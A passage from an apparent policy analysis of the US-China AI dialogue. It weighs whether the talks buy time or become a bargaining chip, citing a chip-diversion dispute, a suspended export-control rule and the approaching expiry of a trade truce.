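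Sceptics in each country can also argue that the other is using the talks to buy time, China to catch up or the United States to extend its lead. The AI dialogue doesn't slow anyone's research, so it can buy time only if a government delays some other measure to protect the talks. Something like this may have happened in the chip dispute. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). This is weak evidence against the AI dialogue because Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, the Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and any delay would have protected the whole relationship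 rather than the AI talks.

The best-supported fear is that the talks will become a bargaining chip. In November 2025, less than two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Busan, the US suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)). The timing suggests the suspension was part of the trade truce. China has also treated cooperation as negotiable. For example, it suspended work with the US on crime and climate change over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

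The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports Bloomberg's view that the dispute over the November chip rule might affect the first session of the AI dialogue. Xi still met Trump that week, and Beijing does not appear to have suspended the dialogue. This is encouraging, but the two presidents were on good terms, and China may still take countermeasures. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and public comment on the chip rule closes nine days later. Before then, the two governments could put the incident channel's contact offices outside their finance and trade ministries and promise in writing to keep them open whatever happens to tariffs or chips.
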